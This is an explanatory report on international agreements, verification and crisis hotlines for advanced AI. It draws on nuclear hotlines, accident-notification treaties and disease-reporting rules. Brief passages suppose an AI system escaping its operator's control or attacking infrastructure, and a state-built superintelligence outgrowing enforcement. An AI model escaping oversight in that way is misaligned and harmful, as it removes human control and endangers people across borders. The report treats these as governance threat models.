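# International agreements and crisis channels for advanced AI, and the problem of enforcement

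## What international agreements are and what enforcing one means

International agreements on advanced AI are commitments between governments about how they will develop, limit or oversee the most capable AI systems, and how they will warn each other when one causes an emergency. Some are declarations that leaders sign at summits. Others, so far only proposed, are treaties with inspectors and penalties. All of them draw on rules and habits that states developed for borders, trade and weapons. They also have the same weakness as those older arrangements, because only other governments can do much when a government breaks its commitments.

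### Why advanced AI raises the question

Harm from an AI system can start in one country and reach another. Elmgren and Koh give two examples in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. In one, thieves steal the weights of a leading model (the numbers that let anyone who has them run it) and copies spread around the world. In the other, a compromised system attacks critical infrastructure in several countries at once. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as an event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. Software can do damage within hours, but a call on the Defense Telephone Link, a military line between Washington and Beijing, requires 48 hours' notice. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a paper on that year's incidents with autonomous AI agents, notes that laboratories,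 cloud providers and regulators in different jurisdictions also have no agreed procedure for disclosing an incident that affects them all.

Competition makes governments and companies reluctant to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warned that AI capabilities might soon outrun human control and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed the obstacles, including a White House that does not want the United States to lose its edge over China. In China, the state-run newspaper Global Times attributed the appeals to a wish to keep market dominance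 in *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026). A government that sees a rival's call for restraint as a trick will want more than a promise before it restrains its own companies.

### Treaties and political commitments

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. The standard definition comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, and applies whatever the document is called. A political commitment is a declaration, accord or joint statement that the participating states do not intend to be legally binding.

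An agreement's title is a poor guide to whether it is legally binding. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives two examples of texts called "declarations". The 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration states aspirations. Whether a text is binding depends on the common intention of the states involved. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that codifies international law, is drafting guidance on how to establish that intention, and *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) sets out the first five draft conclusions. A clause stating that a text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to establish that it isn't, but may not be if other provisions contradict it. For instance, the text might also contain a procedure for settling disputes. If a text doesn't specify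 whether it is binding, lawyers have to weigh all the evidence together, including the circumstances in which states adopted it and how they behaved afterwards.

A state that breaks a treaty acts unlawfully, and the other parties may then have legal remedies. These include suspending the treaty and taking countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, meant to make the offender comply again. If a state breaks a political commitment, the others gain no such rights, but they can complain or withdraw favours they were never obliged to grant.

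An agreement can be binding without being enforceable. Oyarzabal (2024), a member of the Commission, objected to conflating the two, arguing that an agreement is not made non-binding by the lack of a way to enforce it or bring a claim under it. A treaty with no inspectors, court or penalties binds its parties as fully as one that has all three.

### How a state becomes bound

States consent to treaties in stages, and the public signing is often an early one. For routine agreements between two countries, signature alone may be enough. More important treaties usually provide for signature subject to ratification. Signing then shows that a government intends to continue the process. In the meantime, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires the state not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it will not join.

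A state ratifies a treaty by telling the other parties that it consents to be bound. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so a president could sign an AI treaty that the country never ratifies.

Even a ratified treaty creates its main obligations only once it enters into force, and the parties can choose the conditions for that. By default, every negotiating state must have consented, but treaties among many countries commonly set a fixed number of ratifications. The *Treaty Reference Guide* notes that some also require certain kinds of state to be among the ratifiers. Negotiators of an AI treaty could use such a condition so that nobody has to stop work until the leading AI powers have joined.

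Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. It does not bind other states without their consent. This is a serious gap, because a country that wants to keep building advanced AI can decline to join.

No authority above states can enforce an agreement the way police can enforce a court order against a citizen. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or force in some circumstances, but the United States and China can each veto such a decision. Other states, acting alone or together, therefore have to do the compelling.

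### Communication, verification, findings and responses

People who call for an AI agreement "with teeth" may mean any of four functions, and an agreement can provide one without the others.

Communication means telling another government something, sometimes through a notification, which is a message in an agreed format about an event or activity. Elmgren and Koh propose a channel between the United States and China for communication only. Participation would be voluntary, neither side would take on enforceable commitments, and officials would keep accusations and intelligence matters out of it. These limits make the channel easier to agree on, but they also leave each government to decide what it tells the other.

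Verification is how each party checks whether the others are keeping the agreement. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), aims to stop states from building AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks. It combines several verification methods. Each party would use its own "national technical means", the arms control term for satellites and other ways of watching from outside. Parties would also protect whistleblowers. Credible information about dangerous work could lead to a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice.

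Somebody has to decide whether the evidence amounts to a breach, and this step has caused more trouble than one might expect. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recalls the "Yellow Rain" affair, in which the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration failed to convince many of its own allies, who concluded that they could not rely on American evidence. Roberts adds that such doubts also arise because arguing about the evidence is more convenient than joining in the punishment.

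The response is whatever other states do once a breach is found, from public criticism to trade sanctions or rearmament. Enforcement, in the strict sense, means the penalties for a party found in breach and the procedure for imposing them. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, complained in 1961 that governments were absorbed in detecting violations and had hardly considered what they would do next. Forty years later, Roberts pointed to many more institutions for enforcement, but also to an obstacle that grows with the number of parties. States that do not feel threatened by a violation have little reason to help punish it. Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance with its nuclear obligations, and East Asian states had shown little interest in doing the same with Iraq.

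### Hotlines and high-bandwidth channels

Communication channels differ in how much information they carry and how often people use them. A hotline is a dedicated line between governments, kept for emergencies. *The CATALINK Brief* (2026), from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes a modern design in which leaders of nuclear-armed states could exchange text messages within minutes on a simple, robust device. A short message is enough to deny an attack or ask for time, and simple equipment is more likely to work in a crisis.

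A high-bandwidth channel is a standing link that routinely carries detailed technical information between people who can interpret it. Suppose an AI system in one country starts breaking into electricity networks in another. A leader could use a hotline to say that the government did not order the attack, while engineers could use a high-bandwidth channel to explain which model was involved, how it got access and what had stopped it elsewhere. The engineers would first need a shared vocabulary. This is one reason Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want the two governments to agree on definitions, exchange information regularly, settle notification procedures and review incidents afterwards.

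Better equipment will not make either kind of channel work if nobody at the other end dares to answer. At a workshop on nuclear crises described in IST's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations*, the former US defence official David Helvey stressed that hotlines depend on trust and on people who already have authority to speak. Regular use can build some of both, but it is also risky, because details that help a rival contain a dangerous system may also help it build one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), co-written by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, treats the spread of dangerous capabilities as one of the main risks of technical cooperation and argues that the size of the risk depends on the subject. A warning that a model has escaped its operator's control reveals little, while a full account of the software flaws it exploited could reveal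 a great deal.

### When cheating pays

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will probably not deter a violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. A small model makes the point exact. Let G be what a state gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if the others catch it, and p the probability that they do. A caught cheater forfeits the gain and suffers the loss. On average, then, cheating pays when

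(1 − p)G > pL

or, after rearranging, when p is below G/(G + L).

If the gain from cheating is 10 and the loss from being caught is 5, a state benefits from cheating until the probability of detection reaches 10/15, or about 0.67. If the loss rises to 20, the threshold falls to 10/30, or about 0.33. With a 50% chance of being caught, a state would cheat in the first case and comply in the second, even though inspection is equally good in both. Verification raises p and enforcement raises L, so within limits a strong response can make up for weak inspection.

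Deterrence depends on the loss the cheater expects. If it thinks the others will impose the penalty of 20 only half the time, its expected loss drops to 10 and the threshold rises back to 0.5. According to Roberts, Iklé worried that a violator might discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction. Iklé also saw little deterrent value in "restorative" measures, which return the military balance to where it would have been without the agreement. In the model, these make L roughly zero, so cheating is worthwhile unless detection is certain. Only punitive measures, which leave the violator worse off than if it had complied, lower the threshold. The states that carry them out must spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, so a cheater may doubt that they will follow through.

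Among other things, the model leaves out the possibility of error. Inspectors can accuse an innocent state, and a company can break the rules without its government's knowledge. False accusations weaken deterrence because a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply. Suppose a complying state has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly suffering the loss of 20. Compliance then has an expected loss of 2, and the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 0.33 to 0.40.

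The model also leaves out reputation. A government known for breaking treaties may find it harder to get the next one, even if nobody imposes sanctions. Iklé expected little from world opinion, though, because he thought people soon forget violations. The model doesn't include fear of the other side either. A state may cheat because it believes its rival is already cheating. G then includes avoiding the harm of being left behind, and better verification can lower G by showing that the rival is complying.

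The hardest case for AI is a gain so large that no later penalty matters. With G at 1,000 and L at 20, the detection probability has to reach about 0.98 to deter cheating. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes the other parties can still take the gain away and impose the loss. A state that secretly built superintelligence might become strong enough to prevent both. Detecting the project afterwards would then be no deterrent, so verification would have to expose it while the other parties could still stop it.

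## The Moscow–Washington hotline and the nuclear notification centres

In October 1962, after the United States found Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island, the US and Soviet governments had no quick way of writing to each other. Most letters between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, went through an embassy. On 26 October a messenger delivered a long, conciliatory letter from Khrushchev to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., according to the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). It was then 9:43 a.m. in Washington. Embassy staff translated the letter, encoded it and cabled it in sections. The first section reached the State Department at 6 p.m. and the last at 9 p.m., more than eleven hours after the embassy received the letter. The next day Kennedy's advisers had a second statement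 from Khrushchev that seemed to contradict the letter, and they could not tell which he had written first.

Kennedy and Khrushchev began to go around their own diplomats. Mullins (2013), in *Embassy Moscow*, found from State Department records that radio announcements and notes handed to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, travelled faster than embassy cables. When Khrushchev gave way over the radio on 28 October, Kennedy answered the broadcast "even though the official text has not yet reached me" (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962). Kennedy's promise to take American missiles out of Turkey was secret and could not be broadcast, so his brother Robert gave it to Dobrynin orally.

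### The memorandum of June 1963

The idea of a direct line was already several years old. According to the State Department history in the Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, both governments included better communication between leaders in their 1962 disarmament plans, but the Soviet Union would not separate this measure from the rest of its programme until after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States proposed a link in December 1962, Moscow accepted in April 1963, and negotiators signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June.

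The main text of the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, fits on a single page. Each government had to keep its own end of the link working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its head of government, but neither had to send anything. In *Close Calls*, a study of hotlines by two communication scholars, Taylor and Bean (2022) suspect that this was a compromise, because leaders may have worried that having or using a hotline would make their nuclear threats less believable.

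An annex specified a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each leader wrote in his own language, so each side needed teleprinters that could print the other's. The United States supplied four sets of English-language teleprinters and the Soviet Union supplied four Russian sets, with a year's spare parts. The machines for Washington came from East Germany and went to the Pentagon, not the White House, as Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) recounts.

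The two sides encrypted their messages with a Norwegian machine that took its key from punched paper tape, so neither had to show the other its own ciphers. They prepared the tapes themselves and delivered them through their embassies. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024) describes a cheap protection against tampering. Each roll carried a stamp on its side, which would distort if anyone unrolled the tape to copy it, because they could not wind it back tightly enough.

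The hotline carried written messages, not calls on the red telephone shown in popular films. Officials chose text because telephone calls would have required hurried interpreting, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020). A written message also gives the recipient time to read and consult before answering, and it stops either leader from blurting something out. The line opened on 30 August 1963 with the "quick brown fox" typing exercise and the numerals, which let Moscow check every key. Operators tested it every day from then on.

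The first circuits were more vulnerable to accidents than the planners had hoped. A 1971 agreement added two satellite links, one through the Intelsat system and one through Soviet Molniya satellites, but they did not come into service until 1978. The *Annex to the Agreement*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, required the old circuits to stay in use until then. Fax machines followed in 1986 so that leaders could send maps and drawings. Since 2008 the two sides have exchanged formal messages by email over a dedicated network, while the operators coordinate by chat. Presidents' ordinary telephone and video calls use other routes, according to the website Electrospaces.

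### What leaders sent, and what it changed

Neither government has published a list of the hotline's uses, and sources disagree about the first. The Arms Control Association dates the first use to Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* describes a message of 5 June 1967 as the first substantive one.

That morning Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours, and the superpowers backed opposite sides. Premier Alexei Kosygin's first message left Moscow at 7:47 a.m. Washington time and arrived twelve minutes later. According to *Hot Line*, a page on The Liberty Incident, a website about an American ship attacked during the war, the message came in at the Pentagon. This apparently surprised the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who then had the line extended to the White House.

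Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was in the White House for the exchanges and described them the following year in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. By his account, the American operators asked Moscow how to address the premier and then sent President Lyndon Johnson's first message to "Comrade Kosygin", which made the Russians wonder whether Johnson was making fun of them. A more serious problem arose on 6 June, when Johnson proposed a ceasefire with a withdrawal of troops and Kosygin did not answer for more than eight hours. During that time the Soviet envoy at the United Nations, who was out of touch with Kosygin, accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal, which was a worse deal than Washington would probably have given him.

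Thompson thought the best use of the hotline came on 8 June. Israeli forces had torpedoed the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and the aircraft he had sent to the scene. Thompson said that this made a big impression on the Russians. The hotline's designers had this kind of danger in mind, since a Soviet commander who saw American aircraft heading towards the fighting could easily have misread their purpose.

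Two days later, with Israeli troops advancing in Syria, Kosygin used the same line to threaten that the Soviet Union would act on its own, by military means if necessary, unless the troops stopped within hours. He wrote that a clash could lead to a "grave catastrophe". The operators' notations in the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* show how much faster messages moved than in 1962.

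| Message to Washington | Handed over or sent (Washington time) | Arrived | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev's letter, 26 October 1962 | 9:43 a.m. | 9:00 p.m. (last section, State Department) | 11 hours 17 minutes |
| Kosygin's threat, 10 June 1967 | 8:48 a.m. | 9:05 a.m. (president) | 17 minutes |
| Kosygin's second message that day | 9:44 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. (president) | 21 minutes |
| Kosygin's third message that day | 11:31 a.m. | 11:43 a.m. (president) | 12 minutes |

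The 1967 times include a quick translation. Because the original was in Russian, Thompson could also check for himself that Kosygin had written "including military".

Johnson still had to find out whether the complaint was true. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, tried to learn through friendly embassies in Damascus how far the Israelis had advanced. Johnson sent Kosygin a calm reply, but he also approved McNamara's suggestion to turn the US Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean as a warning. According to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, Helms had pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the turn to Moscow at once. Tension fell when televised proceedings at the UN Security Council showed that Israel had accepted a ceasefire.

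The State Department's history credits the hotline with preventing a misunderstanding about American fleet movements. But Harvard's Miller notes in *Nuclear Hotlines* that the line made the crisis worse at one critical moment, and that the fighting stopped at least partly because Israel had finished taking the Golan Heights. The Liberty message is stronger evidence for the hotline, because the danger there was a possible mistake. On 10 June the two leaders understood each other quite well but disagreed about what Israel should do, and faster messages could not settle that disagreement.

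Both governments later used the hotline mostly to complain or apply pressure. During the India–Pakistan war of 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, sent Moscow a hotline message "to keep up the pressure", as he wrote in his memoirs. In the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used it to complain that Israel had broken a ceasefire, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. His *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) reached Washington at 12:36 p.m. on 23 October. Nixon, relaying Israel's account as Brezhnev had relayed Egypt's, replied 34 minutes later that he understood the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire.

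The most alarming Soviet message of that war seems not to have gone over the hotline. On the evening of 24 October, Brezhnev called for joint Soviet–American action in the Middle East, and Washington read this as a threat to send Soviet troops alone if it refused. Kissinger ranked the message among the gravest challenges a Soviet leader had made to an American president, and the United States put its forces on a higher nuclear alert that night. The archive copy of the *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) is filed with the papers that Kissinger exchanged with Dobrynin and has no hotline marking.

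In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to demand that Soviet troops leave Afghanistan. UPI (1979) reported that he sent the message on a Friday and received an answer early on Saturday. Carter (1979) warned that the invasion could become "a fundamental and long-lasting turning point" in relations. The CC CPSU Politburo (1979), the Soviet party's ruling committee, approved a reply that rejected his assessment outright. The troops stayed for nine years, but the message had made Carter's position clear. Simon and Simon (2024), in *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, compare the two powers to members of a community so small that it would collapse if it expelled an offender. Such members must find milder ways to show their anger before they turn to more serious ones, and the hotline gave the two powers a milder way.

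### The case against hotlines

Sceptics can find most of their evidence in this record. Nobody used the hotline in the weeks before the 1967 war, when a warning might have done more good than after the fighting began. A leader who wants to bully or mislead can do it over a secure line as easily as by letter. Miller, who favours hotlines but sets out these objections fairly, adds that speed can do harm. A slow, vague exchange sometimes gives one side room to back down without embarrassment, and a message between two leaders can bypass the officials and intelligence reports that would have corrected it. He quotes an analysis of nuclear risks which concludes that hotlines work only if each side trusts the other to want the crisis resolved.

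The strategist Desmond Ball argued in 1991 that the link would not physically survive a nuclear exchange, although its planners had hoped it might help leaders limit or end one.

The objections about threats and deception are weaker than they look, because governments threatened and deceived each other without using the hotline. On 16 October 1962 Khrushchev told the American ambassador in person that a port the Soviet Union was building in Cuba was only for fishing boats, when Soviet missiles were already on the island. Brezhnev appears to have sent his demand of October 1973 through the Soviet embassy. Compared with the same crisis without a fast, private line, having one rarely adds any danger except the temptation to answer too quickly, and communicating in text reduces that temptation.

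Trust is the harder problem, because the recipient of a hotline message has to decide whether to believe it. Johnson's account of the aircraft near the Liberty was believable because he had little reason to lie and Soviet ships were in the area. His assurances about Israeli restraint were less believable, and Kosygin told him that events had not confirmed them. Miller answers the sceptics by comparing a hotline to an insurance policy. It costs little and may help when both leaders want to avoid a war and need to tell each other so, but it will not help if one of them wants the war.

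### Widening the channel

Leaders who use a hotline once every few years get almost no practice with it. From 1971 the two governments added lower-level contacts on narrower subjects. An agreement on nuclear accidents, signed the same day as the satellite upgrade, listed events that each side should report to the other, including unexplained nuclear weapons incidents and missile launches that might look hostile.

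American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely in the 1960s, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. On 25 May 1972 John Warner, the US navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and use agreed signals, and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Each navy also had to give three to five days' warning of exercises that endangered shipping or aircraft. Soviet negotiators had wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused, and the agreement leaves the safe distance to the captains' judgement.

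The agreement has no inspectors or penalties. The navies report incidents to each other through their attachés and send delegations to an annual review. An officer with a complaint can bring charts and photographs, and the other delegation has the experience to recognise a dangerous manoeuvre. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when Washington cut most other military contacts. Each navy had a direct interest in preventing collisions, which could kill its own sailors.

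By the 1980s Warner was a senator, and he and his colleague Sam Nunn proposed that Americans and Soviets jointly staff centres for managing nuclear crises. The Reagan administration preferred something more modest. Under a September 1987 agreement, each government opened a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in its own capital with its own staff, and both centres began work in 1988. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. They exchange notifications but do not negotiate or manage crises. The hotline remains reserved for heads of government.

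Duty officers staff the American centre around the clock. Most of the messages they handle are routine by design. Each notification has fixed fields for details such as the type of missile, the place and the date, so the officers at the other end can translate it quickly and spot a missing entry. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of any test of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date and the areas of launch and impact. Either government may also send a message that no treaty requires, as a gesture of goodwill.

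Arms control treaties generated most of the messages. New START, in force from February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and required both to report changes in their forces, such as the movement of a missile from one base to another, often within five days. By early 2023 the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under this treaty alone, or roughly 2,000 a year. Analysts in either capital could track individual missiles throughout their service, and inspectors could visit a base and check the notifications against what they saw. This comes close to a high-bandwidth channel, although the engineers took no part in the daily exchange.

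In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the system to computer security. They agreed that the centres could carry questions and warnings about cyber incidents that looked like a threat to national security. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical details of malicious software, and a voice line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official at Russia's Security Council. The best-known use came in 2016, when Obama warned Moscow over the cyber hotline against interfering in the American presidential election (Walker and Facini, 2022, *Atlas of Crisis Communications*). His message was an accusation, and a channel meant for clearing up misunderstandings was of little use once the American government believed it knew what Russia was doing.

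### What outlived New START

Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending New START. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia now also ended its data exchanges and notifications under the treaty, but promised to stay within the limits on warheads and launchers. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It withheld its own half-yearly data in response, and from June it also stopped reporting the status and location of its missiles and launchers. It described these steps as countermeasures under international law.

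Both sides kept giving advance notice of missile tests because a separate 1988 agreement required it. In November 2024 Russia warned the United States through the risk reduction centres about half an hour before it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, although the agreement does not cover missiles of that range. The US and Russian militaries had also set up a line in the first weeks of the full-scale war to prevent accidental clashes between their forces around Ukraine.

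New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its text allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. The limits on warheads lapsed, along with the legal duty to report on the forces they covered. The hotline, the centres and the agreement on missile tests have legal foundations separate from the treaty.

This separation is one reason the links lasted. If the governments had put everything into a single arms control treaty, a dispute over warhead numbers or Ukraine could have ended the launch notifications too. The 1963 annex also let the two sides' technical agencies agree on maintenance and operating questions, so improvements to the line did not always have to wait for a summit. Daily tests and routine messages kept the staff occupied in quiet years and made faults more likely to be found in peacetime than during a war.

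The main reason, though, is that each sender gains from sending. A government that tests a long-range missile without warning risks its rival mistaking the test for an attack. In the cheating model, the gain from breaking the rule is close to zero or negative, so the rule needs hardly any enforcement. Reports on missile locations, by contrast, gave a rival useful information and mainly benefited the side that received them, and they stopped within months of the political break.

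Launches are also easy to check, since satellites and radar detect them whether or not anyone announces them. A government that tried to hide one would soon be caught. A similar centre for AI incidents would lack this advantage, because a company or ministry can often hide a misbehaving AI system from foreign governments.

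## Treaty duties to report nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

The hotline and the launch notices connect two rival states. A reactor accident or an epidemic can harm dozens of countries, and most states have joined treaties that require them to report both, though neither treaty sets a penalty for failing to do so.

### How Sweden found out about Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. At about 10 a.m. on Monday, Sweden's radiation authority learned that radiation alarms had gone off at the Forsmark nuclear plant as employees left through the gates. The plant's reactors showed nothing abnormal, but the workers had just crossed open ground, which suggested that the contamination came from outside the plant.

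The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes how scientists traced the source within about three hours. Sweden's defence research institute ran a network of sensitive air samplers, built to check compliance with nuclear test bans. The mix of radioactive elements on its Stockholm filter could only have come from a reactor accident. Weather data showed that the air had crossed Ukraine, Belarus, Lithuania and Latvia, which ruled out every Swedish reactor. By about 1 p.m. the scientists had a list of five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

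Sweden's embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet authorities about an accident. According to the Kyiv Post, they denied it, and they still did not confirm it when the embassy asked again that afternoon. At 9 p.m. Moscow time, nearly 68 hours after the explosion, a newsreader announced in four sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl. UPI reported that it was the first nuclear accident the Soviet Union had acknowledged.

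The Soviet leadership had discussed the announcement that same day. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986) records that Mikhail Gorbachev, the party leader, wanted a statement quickly. The official who reported on the accident preferred to contain the radiation first. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador to Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. The prime minister mentioned that the cloud had reached Vilnius the day before, but nobody proposed warning the countries downwind. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested telling friendly states because they bought Soviet nuclear equipment. Gorbachev answered that the Soviet public should come first.

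Bad news had also been slow to reach Moscow. The prime minister told the meeting that Saturday's reports had been fairly calm, and that the situation looked worse once senior officials flew to the site. Within the Soviet state, the civil defence organisation opposed silence and pressed for prompt measures to inform the population, according to *Political Fallout* (2017), a study of the emergency response.

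### The Early Notification Convention

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It needed the consent of only three states to take effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* records that Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway consented by signing on the first day, and the convention entered into force a month later. It now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

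Under Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986, reproduced in full by the Centre for International Law), a state must report an accident that meets three conditions. The accident must involve a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a waste store or a shipment of nuclear fuel. It must release radioactive material or be likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that could matter for safety in another state. The duty extends to accidents involving private companies under the state's jurisdiction.

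Once the conditions are met, the state must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear energy. It can notify the countries directly or through the IAEA. The first message gives the nature, time and place of the accident. The state then sends further details as it learns them, including the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather, radiation readings and any protective measures. Every party must keep a contact point available at all hours.

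The convention sets no deadline in hours, and the state where the accident happened first decides whether the release could matter abroad. Italy and Saudi Arabia objected to this threshold and wanted states to report every accident. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a party can opt out of both, as the United States, China, Russia and France have done.

States do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, which are not on the list of events that require notification. Under Article 3, states "may" notify others of accidents outside the list. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states promised to report nuclear-weapon accidents voluntarily. India called the omission a serious defect but ratified anyway, citing those promises. Governments that want to keep military AI out of a reporting treaty could copy this compromise, though it leaves other countries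 relying on a political commitment for some of the most dangerous accidents.

### Fukushima

The convention had its hardest test on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The difficulty was finding out what was happening inside the reactors. Concealment was never likely, because people around the world were watching the disaster on television.

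The IAEA (2011) published a log of the first hours of the Fukushima accident. IAEA earthquake specialists raised the alarm 56 minutes after the earthquake, and IAEA staff made contact with the Japanese regulator 39 minutes later. The regulator's first message on the emergency website came almost three hours after the earthquake and mentioned only the Onagawa plant. The second message, an hour later, mentioned Fukushima Daiichi. By early June, Japan had sent more than 950 messages.

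Japan supplied this information under the optional Article 3, so it did not have to declare that the release could affect safety in another country, even though this was one of the worst reactor accidents in history. The IAEA later concluded that communication with the Japanese contact point was difficult at first and improved after its director general visited Tokyo and left liaison officers there. The IAEA had no mandate at the time to forecast how the accident might develop. Governments gave their citizens in Japan conflicting advice, partly because they lacked information. Member states have since asked the IAEA for forecasts.

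Other countries could at least check the radiation themselves. Thirty-seven sent the IAEA their own measurements, and the organisation that monitors for nuclear tests added data from its worldwide network.

### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind 196 states, go further because the World Health Organization (WHO) does not have to wait for the affected government to report an outbreak. Under the previous version, governments had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and WHO depended on what they chose to send. Governments changed both rules because of the epidemic of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease that Chinese officials at first covered up in 2002 and 2003.

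States must now report some diseases, such as smallpox and new types of human influenza, every time. For other events, national officials answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A state that answers yes to two of the questions must notify WHO within 24 hours. An unidentified disease can qualify, so officials do not have to wait until they know the cause. But the 24 hours start when officials finish their assessment, not when the first patient falls ill. The regulations allow up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report once it reaches the national level, but they do little about a report that is delayed in a city or province.

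WHO may also use unofficial sources, including news reports, doctors' networks and other governments. It then asks the country concerned to verify the report, and the country must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate, WHO can share what it knows with other states when the danger is great enough. It cannot send investigators without the government's consent.

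### The first weeks of COVID-19

WHO first heard of COVID-19 through unofficial sources. Its office in China found a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website, and its headquarters picked up a report on ProMED, an international disease-alert network based in the United States. WHO initially gave the impression that China had reported the outbreak, but corrected its account in 2020, Dawn reported.

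| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO finds the Wuhan notice and the ProMED report |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify the reports |
| 3 January | China gives WHO information about the cluster of cases |
| 11–12 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome, and the government shares sequences with WHO |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
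| 20 January | A senior Chinese expert says publicly that the virus spreads between people |
| 21 January | WHO says there is evidence of at least some spread between people |
| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan; WHO's emergency committee is divided and WHO declares no emergency |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency |

The unofficial route worked well on the first day. The next three weeks were more damaging, because other governments knew about the outbreak but not how easily the virus spread.

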